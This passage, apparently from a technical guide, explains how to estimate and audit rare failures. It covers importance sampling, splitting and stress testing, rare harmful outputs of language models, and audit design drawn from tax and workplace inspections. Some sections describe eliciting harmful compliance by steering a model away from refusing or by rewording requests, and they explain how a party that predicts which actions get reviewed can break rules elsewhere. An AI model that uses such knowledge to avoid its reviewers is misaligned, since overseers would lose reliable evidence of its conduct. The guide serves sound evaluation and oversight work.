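3. Draw n cases from the second distribution and run the system on each.
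4. Multiply each result by its weight, p/q, and take the average.

estimate = (1/n) × sum of y × p/q

As in inverse-probability weighting, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. Here, though, the tester generates new cases instead of choosing from existing ones.

Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier only when an invoice is duplicated, the supplier's record is missing and the approval filter times out. Each happens independently in 1% of runs, so the failure rate is one in a million. The tester runs the agent in a simulator that raises each rate to 50%. The agent now fails in one run out of eight, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million.

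In 800 runs, the tester would expect about 100 failures. The estimate is 100 × 0.000008 / 800, or one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Direct sampling would need about 114 million runs for the same precision.

### When the sampler misses a way of failing

The tester knew which three conditions caused the failure. Now suppose the agent also pays the wrong supplier when three other conditions coincide, which is equally likely. The true failure rate is then two in a million. But the simulator leaves each of the other conditions at its usual 1%, so 800 runs have only a 0.08% chance of including a failure of the second kind. The tester will almost certainly report one in a million, half the true rate, with the same narrow interval, and will be unable to detect the error from the results.

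The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a very rare, large overestimate offsets the usual underestimate. In about one audit in 10,000, the second kind of failure would appear in a run with none of the first three conditions. That run would have a weight of about 7.8 and raise the estimate to almost 1%, nearly 5,000 times the true rate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns of the same problem. When the sampler concentrates on one failure region and misses another, the results look as if the set of failures were smaller.

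Liu and colleagues showed how large this error can be in a small language model that writes stories. They counted a story as a failure if a classifier scored its toxicity above a threshold. They estimated the probability of failure with two methods that sample from a distribution tuned to the failure, and both estimates were within 8% of the true value. They then lowered the threshold, which made failures about 6.6 times as common, and reused the same samples. Both new estimates were about 60% too low because the samplers had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

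Researchers have proposed several safeguards:

- **Cover every region.** The 2021 paper divides the failures into regions and finds the most likely failure in each, called a *dominating point*. The sampler then draws from a mixture that covers all of these points. This gives a guarantee of efficiency, but only if the tester has found every point.
- **Learn the regions first.** *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) addresses systems whose failure regions are unknown. It combines dominating points with a step that learns the shape of the failure set, and proposes a certificate for the result.
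- **Keep some of the original distribution.** If a tenth of the runs come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a missed region but doesn't make the sampler much likelier to find it.
- **Check the weights.** Testers often calculate an *effective sample size*, which falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that it can look healthy while the sampler is missing whole groups of failures. In the payment example, every observed failure has the same weight, so this check would give a perfect score.

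Importance sampling is therefore better at showing that a failure rate is high than that it is low. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value, for the same reason that a gambler in fair games rarely turns $1 into $20. No similar limit applies to underestimates. A tester could add 3,000 clean runs from ordinary use, but these would only show that any missed failures have a combined rate below 0.1%, a thousand times the claimed limit of one in a million. To support that claim with fewer than three million runs, the tester needs a separate argument that the sampler covers every important way of failing.

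### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one very unlikely step with several moderately unlikely ones. The tester needs a score for how close each run came to a failure, but doesn't need to know what causes one. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model would produce an extremely long response, which wastes computing time. The score was the response's length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows:

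1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to generate 900 more, going back to the previous prompt whenever a change took the response below 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated this from the new threshold, and the longest tenth reached 8,118 tokens.
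4. They repeated it once more, and 33.5% of the responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one response that long. With six levels of 10% each, the method could estimate a probability of one in a million in 5,500 runs.

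The estimate applies only to the prompts in the test, which were random sequences of 40 tokens. Eshra and colleagues generated them with the help of a second model, and changing that model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use. In all four set-ups where they checked the method against direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They haven't checked estimates for much rarer events.

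Splitting can also miss a failure that has no near misses, such as the double payment at exactly $613, because the program behaves normally at $612.

### Adaptive stress testing

In *adaptive stress testing*, the tester looks for the most likely way that a system could fail. An AI model, called the solver, controls the system's surroundings in a simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a repeated cycle:

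1. The solver chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next movement.
2. The simulator applies it, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was and whether the system has failed.
4. The solver receives a reward, which it learns to increase through reinforcement learning.

The solver gets a higher reward for more likely disturbances. If a run ends without a failure, it gets a penalty based on how far the system was from failing. Suppose the reward for each disturbance is the natural logarithm of its probability. A failure that needs two disturbances, each with a probability of 0.01, then has a total reward of −9.2, while one that needs three has a total of −13.8, so training steers the solver toward the first. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also rewards the solver for more severe failures.

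*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. The researchers also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the earlier search method, and found them more efficiently.

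Also in 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* made a broader case for adversarial testing of AI agents, arguing that standard tests are so inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures that they can create a false sense of safety.

Stress testing doesn't produce a failure rate, because the most likely path to a failure might have a probability of one in ten million while thousands of slightly less likely paths add up to far more. But a tester could use the paths that stress testing finds as starting points for importance sampling, since each is a candidate for a dominating point.

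### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling is harder with text because a passage's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. If an altered model is twice as likely as the original to choose each of ten tokens, the weight of the passage is 1/1,024. Over 50 tokens, it is about 1/10¹⁵. Small differences between the models can therefore produce huge differences between weights.

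*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts with the simpler problem of estimating how often a random input would make a small model choose one particular token next, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the results against about 4.3 billion random runs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than direct sampling.

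*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and reached a less favourable conclusion about importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

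Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the model's internal activity. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the strongest extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. The extrapolation method did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor testing a claim of "under one in a million" might reasonably prefer the extrapolation method, because an underestimate could lead to an unsafe release.

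Later work estimates the probability that a model's whole response will be harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why one response per question isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely response to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per request.

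They then created an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity away from refusing, and used it for importance sampling. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. To limit the importance weights, they could mix the original model's probabilities into every choice of token. This is a weaker safeguard than drawing a tenth of whole responses from the original model, because a 10% share at each token limits the weight to 10 for one token but 10 billion for a ten-token response.

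The estimates also changed greatly with the wording of a request. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would help someone spread xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% when another AI model reworded the request. Samples of 10,000 responses were too small to check the lower figure directly, so it could be an underestimate. A safety claim about one wording would be weak evidence of how the model responds to others.

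Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could calculate separately, such as GPT-2 using a particular token somewhere in a passage of up to 50. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for changing too much. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 128 passages from the retrained copy were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For events between one in ten million and one in 100 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing time direct sampling would have needed, even including retraining.

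The savings were much smaller for events that could happen in several ways. The largest saving was 35-fold when a passage had to contain three particular tokens in a fixed order, but 11-fold when the tokens could appear in any order, partly because the sampler had to cover six possible orders. For a more common event, with a probability of about 1 in 400, retraining made the method use about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling.

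The target behaviour in these tests was also unusually clear. But an agent could delete important data in many ways, and a tester may not know which behaviour to encourage. Yang and colleagues suggest training the copy towards a step the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command, and then counting only the runs where the full failure occurs.

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 method applies a form of splitting to partly written responses, without altering the model. At intervals, it groups the responses, first by the model's internal activity and later by a harm score. It copies responses in groups with few members, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. When the team widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the method's samples, its better settings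 gave errors of 1–2%.

Those small errors are averages over many runs. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the average estimate from a version of the method was off by 1% over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was about 1.7 times the probability itself, so an auditor who can do only one run should expect a rough estimate. The method was only about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples, and grouping responses by harm score alone made it worse than direct sampling.

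### Forecasting failures from small tests

A developer may also want to forecast the worst result among far more questions than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test question produces the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled response has shown it. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict how the highest probability will grow as the number of questions increases.

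Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in questions, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst question in 10,000, and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

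Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the worst result 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. To save computing time, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same instructions.

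Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response, rather than of that sentence. They did this for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately.

Both studies drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. Real users may start asking different kinds of questions, and attackers will look for questions that cause failures. Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the original test, so a forecast for billions of questions would assume that the same pattern continues well beyond that range.

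### Rare failures and concentrated harm

A failure rate doesn't show how likely an auditor is to notice harm while it is happening. That also depends on how many actions the harm requires. Suppose each action has an independent chance r of review, the harm takes k actions, and a reviewer who sees any one of them will recognise the problem. The chance of detection is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| Actions needed for the harm | Chance of detection with 1% of actions reviewed | With 10% reviewed |
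|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

An agent could lose $100,000 in 100 wrong payments of $1,000 or in a single wrong payment. An auditor who reviews 1% of actions has a 63% chance of catching at least one of the small payments and a 1% chance of catching the large one. If reviewers overlook half of the failures they review, these chances fall to 39% and 0.5%.

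Timing makes the difference larger. If reviewers check each selected payment soon after it happens, they have a 26% chance of noticing the problem within the first 30 small payments, in time to prevent most of the loss. With one large payment, even reviewing every action afterwards would only confirm that the money had gone. Yang and colleagues list similar cases for AI agents, including deleting a production database and leaking sensitive data.

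A reviewer has to approve actions like these before they take effect. The review budget can cover this if few actions are both irreversible and serious. Suppose 150 of the agent's 100,000 actions are both. Reviewing all of them in advance would leave 350 of the 500 reviews for a random sample of the remaining actions. If that sample contains no failures, it is still large enough to support a claim of "under 1%" for those actions.

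The operator can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. A review within that time can then prevent the harm. Both approaches depend on the operator identifying the dangerous actions beforehand.

Rare-event estimates can help an operator decide which actions are worth reviewing in advance. If a type of payment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $10 per payment, so a $5 review that reliably catches the error is worthwhile. At one in 100 million, the expected loss is only 10 cents, which is less than the review costs. If an estimate misses the most likely way of failing, the operator could drop a review that was worth keeping.

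## Dividing the budget between targeted and random reviews

Risk scores, guided searches and rare-event estimates work best when someone has guessed roughly where the failures are. An auditor can guard against a wrong guess by drawing some reviews at random. Random reviews usually find fewer failures than targeted ones, so the auditor has to decide how much of the review budget to give them.

### What random reviews add

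Suppose the auditor of the agent's log uses 400 of the 500 reviews on payments and deletions and draws the other 100 at random from the whole log. The targeted reviews should find about 16 failures, while the random ones will probably find none.

The random reviews still help measure the overall failure rate, which reviews of payments and deletions alone can't do. If all 100 find no failures, the auditor can say the rate is under 3%.

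Random reviews can also reveal a failure that nobody predicted. Suppose a software update makes 2% of routine actions break the rules. The 100 random reviews would have an 85% chance of including at least one of these failures, while the targeted reviews would include none.

The results also provide training data for the next risk score. If the auditor trains the score only on payments and deletions, the training data will include no examples of failures in routine actions.

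A plausible risk score can miss failures, as it has in workplace inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has often chosen which workplaces to inspect by their injury rates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), when OSHA relied on injury rates alone, it inspected many firms that were fully compliant. It also missed dangerous firms whose rates were low, either because they reported injuries inaccurately or because their hazards hadn't yet caused serious harm.

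### How reviews can keep returning to the same places

A risk score trained on the reviews it targeted can get worse over time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a simple model of police patrols. One officer visits one of two districts each day. The chance of visiting a district equals that district's share of all crimes recorded so far, and only the officer's visits add new records.

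Suppose two districts each start with one recorded crime, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. An early find in one district makes the officer more likely to return there and find more, even though the districts are identical and the visits should divide evenly. In the long run, every possible division of visits is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of them.

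If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the second district eventually receives all the visits, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and visits find crime at the average rates, the second district's share of visits would reach 52%, equal to its share of the crime, after about 3,300 visits. Its share would keep rising and reach 60% after about 134,000 visits. With rates of 10% and 30%, the second district would receive 90% of visits after about 11,000 visits, although it has only 75% of the crime.

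Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more often. Suppose two districts both have a 10% crime rate, but one receives 900 of 1,000 visits. Officers find about 90 crimes there and 10 in the other district. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves nine from each district, which correctly suggests equal rates. Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction without discarding any data.

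They tested the remedy in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. In a comparison of two districts, one should have received 56.7% of the visits, but the uncorrected model eventually sent every visit there. The corrected model settled close to the right share.

Adding residents' crime reports reduced the feedback but didn't remove it, so an auditor who adds customer complaints to the agent's review results could have the same problem. The correction assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true crime rates. It also requires every place to have some chance of a visit. In an audit, random reviews provide that chance.

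### The US tax agency's two kinds of audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps its random and targeted audits separate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe how the two kinds work:

- **Research audits** cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year. The strata depend on income and the tax credits claimed, and auditors check nearly every line of a return.
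- **Operational audits** aim to collect unpaid tax. Returns with a high risk score are more likely to receive one, and auditors concentrate on particular issues.

The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which it had recently put at $441 billion. It also trains the risk score only on research audits, so past targeting can't distort the score the way it distorted the police model.

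The separation has drawbacks. Research audits are expensive, and critics object that they burden people who have paid the right tax. The number of these audits was already falling when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and the IRS was under pressure to reduce it further. The agency also loses information because it doesn't use operational audits to improve the score or the estimate of individual under-reporting.

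### Adaptive bin sampling

Henderson's team, which included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both collect tax and measure the gap. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works as follows each year:

1. Train a model on earlier audits and use it to predict how much tax each return under-reports.
2. Set aside some of the highest predictions for certain audit, if desired.
3. Convert the remaining predictions into positive scores that keep the same order. A setting controls how strongly the scores favour risky returns.
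4. Group returns with similar scores into bins.
5. Give each bin a chance of selection proportional to its average score, with an optional minimum.
6. Select a bin at random using those chances, then a return at random within it. Repeat until the budget runs out.
7. Weight the results by each return's chance of audit to estimate the tax gap, and add them to the training data.

Suppose there are 10,000 returns, a budget of 600 audits and no returns set aside for certain audit. The bins might look like this:

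| Bin | Returns | Average score | Expected audits | Chance of audit per return | Weight of each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.57% | 175 |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 10 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 0.9 | 360 | 36% | 2.8 |

Most of the audits go to risky returns, but every return has a known chance of selection. The main weakness is the low-risk bin, where one large error would count 175 times. If the IRS guaranteed 20% of the draws to that bin, the bin would receive about 120 audits and each error would count 58 times.

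### What greedy selection gained and lost

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated these audits as the whole population, so they knew the correct result for every return. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The first two years' choices were random because the model had no results to learn from.

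*Greedy selection* always chose the returns with the highest predictions. The table compares it with random selection, a mixture and two settings of adaptive bin sampling. Bias is the average error in the estimated under-reporting per return, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across 20 repetitions on different subsamples.

| Method | Under-reported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
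|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, but estimating from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

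Greedy selection found more than three times as much tax as random selection but measured under-reporting poorly. It relied on the model to estimate the returns that nobody had audited, and the model had learned mostly from unusually risky returns. Making 10% of the audits random reduced the bias in the estimate by more than half. The audits found about 5% less tax, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

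Estimating from the random audits alone avoids the model's bias, but with only about 60 a year, the estimates varied too much to be useful. The method is unbiased in theory, so the 4.3% bias in the table also reflects the small sample. Adaptive bin sampling could use all 600 audits, which reduced the spread of the estimates by up to a third while finding nearly as much tax.

But the biased mixture, greedy selection with 10% random audits, was usually closest to the truth. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 10%, compared with about 25% for the better adaptive-bin setting. Henderson and colleagues still preferred adaptive bins because many government agencies need estimates they can show are unbiased. More audits could also change the comparison. With 15,000 instead of 600, the spread of the adaptive-bin estimate might fall to about 5%, if it shrank with the square root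 of the sample size, as is usual. The model's bias might also shrink, but this isn't guaranteed.

Greedy selection may also have had an easier task in the study than it would in practice. The study's population was a varied random sample that changed every year, and the model's errors led greedy selection to choose many ordinary returns by accident. The IRS receives over 200 million returns a year, and Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population.

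### Who bears the burden of tax audits

Random audits fall more often on people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS experiment, about 319 of 600 random audits found less than $200, compared with 219 for greedy selection. Making 10% of the greedy audits random added about 11 audits a year that found less than $200. Taxpayers may see these audits as unfair, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the audits can reduce later compliance.

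Methods that found more tax also tended to audit people with higher incomes. Greedy selection with the team's model chose taxpayers with more total income than greedy selection with a simpler model resembling part of the IRS's existing system. A method that gave extra weight to uncertain predictions chose significantly more people with incomes above $1 million than greedy selection did, but found no more tax. The model's errors were larger at high incomes, perhaps because it had fewer examples there or because research audits miss some evasion by the wealthy. An allocation rule that favours uncertainty can therefore audit one group more heavily without finding more tax.

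The choice of goal also matters. The blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) criticises the IRS for giving too much weight to cases that are easy to prove, which leads to many audits of low-income people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. In its hypothetical example, ten people with incomes above $10 million are audited. Nine audits find nothing and the tenth collects $500,000. These audits would collect an average of $50,000 each, but an agency judged on how often it finds wrongdoing would avoid them.

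Henderson and colleagues took no position on what distribution of audits would be fair. They compared audits by income but not by race or ethnicity, which the IRS may not record. A random sample gives everyone in a stratum the same chance of audit, but the targeted audits could still affect some groups more than others.

### Random inspections of high-risk workplaces

Random selection can also show whether reviews do any good. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that chose some inspections by lottery. OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year.

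The programme's main list contained about 3,500 workplaces that had very high injury rates two years earlier, and a second list contained about 7,000 with the next-highest rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on a list, OSHA's software chose some at random. This let Johnson and colleagues compare the chosen workplaces with similar ones that weren't chosen. If OSHA had instead visited the worst workplaces, a later fall in injuries might have meant only that an unusually bad year had ended.

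Each inspection reduced serious injuries by an estimated 9% over five years, or about 2.4 injuries. The difference between workplaces that the lottery chose and those it didn't was smaller, at about 3.5%. That comparison understates the effect of an inspection because, after four years, inspectors had visited only 78% of the chosen workplaces and had also visited 28% of the others.

The size of the effect is less certain than the 9% figure suggests. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis the researchers specified in advance. Over four years, it found 4% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. This estimate didn't adjust for later visits to the comparison group, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the estimate is right, the injuries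 prevented would still be worth about 12 times the cost of an inspection, based on the study's estimated cost of about $54,000 per serious injury.

### Highest risk and largest effect

The workplace with the most injuries isn't always the best one to inspect. Suppose workplace A is expected to have 20 serious injuries over five years without an inspection, and an inspection would prevent 5% of them. Workplace B is expected to have ten, but an inspection there would prevent 30% because its managers would fix the hazards that inspectors found. Inspecting B would therefore prevent three injuries, compared with one at A.

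Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections under three other rules. The blog post by Conversable Economist quotes their results:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
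| Largest predicted effect of inspection | 2.2 times |

The first rule used a longer record than the actual programme, and it achieved most of the gain without machine learning. One year's injury rate can be high by chance, so several bad years are more likely to indicate a lasting problem. The actual programme also ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, whereas the predictions were of total injuries, so some of the gain may have come from visiting larger workplaces.

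Targeting the largest effect did only slightly better than targeting the highest predicted risk. It is also harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened at the same workplace without the inspection. A model can learn to predict injuries from ordinary records, but learning to predict the effect of an inspection requires a comparison like the one OSHA's lottery provides. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, notes that either approach may raise concerns about transparency and fairness if people can't understand how the model selects workplaces.

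These gains come from calculations on past data, since OSHA hasn't tried the three rules. The calculations assume that a new rule wouldn't change how uninspected workplaces behave. To check this, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cut-offs. Those above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be due an inspection, but the ones that inspectors never visited had no fewer injuries than those below. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so a publicly known rule might have a different effect.

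Similarly, if the agent's operator already knows that a type of refund often fails and can't fix it yet, another review of those refunds may change nothing. Looking for a less common fault that the operator could correct immediately may be a better use of the budget.

### Random inspections of polluting plants in India

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happened when the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had to assign extra inspections randomly. The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect.

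According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year.

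The experiment doubled the inspection rate, but compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues then used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In the model, when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. These chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

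This is strong evidence against replacing targeted inspections with random ones when the aim is to reduce harm and the worst violators are few. But the threefold figure comes from simulations, so it depends on both the model and the experiment. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, which suggests that its targeting could have been much better. The researchers could estimate the value of its targeting only because they had random visits to compare with the targeted ones.

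OSHA's lottery, by contrast, selected from a list of dangerous workplaces. An auditor can similarly list twice as many high-risk items as the budget can cover and review a random half. This keeps most of the benefit of targeting and provides a comparison group, but it can't reveal failures among items that never make the list.

### Choosing the random share

The auditor can set the random share based on the claim being tested. The table shows the trade-off for the agent's log if the auditor tests the "under 1%" claim with only the random reviews and uses the rest of the budget to review payments and deletions.

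| Random reviews | Targeted reviews | Expected failures found | Chance of supporting the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1.5 | 57% |
| 299 | 201 | 8.9 | 41% |
| 100 | 400 | 16.3 | 0% |
| 0 | 500 | 20 | 0% |

With 299 random reviews, the auditor finds about six times as many failures as with 500 and still has a reasonable chance of supporting the claim. With fewer than 299, the auditor can't support the claim even if no random review finds a failure. The auditor can reduce this trade-off by drawing the targeted reviews at random from the payments and deletions, then weighting all the results together, as adaptive bin sampling does.

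A law or regulator may set the required precision instead. US government guidance from 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payments to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. To estimate the share of payments that are improper this precisely, a simple random sample would need about 385 reviews if the share were about 10%, and about 1,070 if it were 50%. Estimating the share of money affected usually takes more reviews, because payments vary in size. Guidance from 2021 gave agencies more discretion.

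An auditor mainly worried about unknown failures can set the number of random reviews by choosing the smallest problem worth catching. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure mode that affects 2% of actions, they need 149 random reviews. They could spread these over three monthly audits of 50 if a three-month delay is acceptable and the system doesn't change in the meantime.

An agency can also estimate the price of added precision. In the IRS experiment, moving from the first adaptive-bin setting to the second reduced the spread by 6.5 percentage points and cost about $1 million in tax found over nine years, or roughly $150,000 per point. Moving from the second setting to fully random audits would have cost about $2.8 million per point. The first figure is rough because the two settings' revenues were too close to distinguish reliably, but the difference between the two figures is large.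 An agency could keep adding random audits until the next improvement costs more than it is worth.

The auditor may want a minimum review probability for each group, whatever the overall share. Henderson and colleagues found that a minimum for each bin reduced the spread while keeping most of the revenue.

The share of random reviews can also change over time. Random reviews are most valuable when the risk score is new or the system has just changed. After an update to the agent, its auditor could make 60% of the first month's reviews random, then reduce that share if the old risk score still predicts the failures those reviews find.

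## When the audited party can predict the reviews

When an auditor samples actions at random from the agent's completed log, nobody can change those actions to suit the sample because they have already happened. Many audits lack this protection. A factory may know when the inspector is due, and an operator who learns that the auditor reads only payments and deletions can follow the rules for those and break them elsewhere. The audit then shows only how the audited party behaves when it expects a review, and even 299 clean reviews are no evidence about the rest of its conduct.

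### Inspection games

Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*, where an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who gains by breaking the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications such as arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. In Dresher's classic version, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods, while the inspectee counts the inspections and decides when to cheat.

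Suppose a company runs two sites. An undetected breach gains it 10 at site A and 4 at site B, and getting caught costs it 10 at either. If the inspector visits a site with probability p, the company's expected gain from a breach there is

(1 − p) × gain − p × cost of getting caught

A breach stops being worthwhile once p reaches gain ÷ (gain + cost). That is 10/20 = 0.5 for site A and 4/14, or about 0.29, for site B. The inspector therefore needs an average of 0.79 inspections per period. The inspector can draw a random number between 0 and 1 each period and visit A if it is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.79, and neither otherwise.

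| Rule | Chance of a visit to A | Chance of a visit to B | Average inspections | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 | Complies at both |
| Equal, with the same budget | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.79 | Breaches at A, for an average gain of 2.1 |
| Equal, with a larger budget | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Complies at both |
| Always inspect A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Breaches at B, for a gain of 4 |

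The last rule is a priority list containing only A. It uses more inspections than the risk-weighted rule and still leaves B open to breaches. After 12 periods, the company would have gained 48 from breaches at B, and the inspector would have found no breaches in 12 visits to A.

An adaptive rule can be just as predictable. Suppose the inspector always visits the site with the most recent known failure, and customers' complaints eventually reveal the breaches at B. The inspector moves to B, and the company, which knows the rule, moves its breaches to A.

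### When risk-weighting helps

Equal inspection probabilities deter breaches at every site only if they are high enough for the most tempting one. The average number of inspections is then the number of sites times the highest threshold, whereas risk-weighting needs only the sum of the thresholds. With one site like A and nine like B, equal probabilities require an average of 5.0 inspections and risk-weighting requires 3.1. With ten sites like A, both rules require 5.0, because the saving comes entirely from differences between the groups, as with Neyman allocation.

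"Risk" here means how tempting a breach is, which may not be evident from past failures. If the inspections work, site A has no failures. An adaptive auditor who stopped visiting A because of its good record would remove the inspections that produced that record.

Risk-weighting also depends on the inspector's estimates of the gains. Suppose the inspector can make one visit every period and raises both probabilities in proportion, to 0.64 at A and 0.36 at B. This deters breaches worth up to 17.5 at A and 5.7 at B. Equal probabilities of 0.5 deter breaches worth up to 10 at either site. If a breach at B might really be worth 8, equal probabilities are safer.

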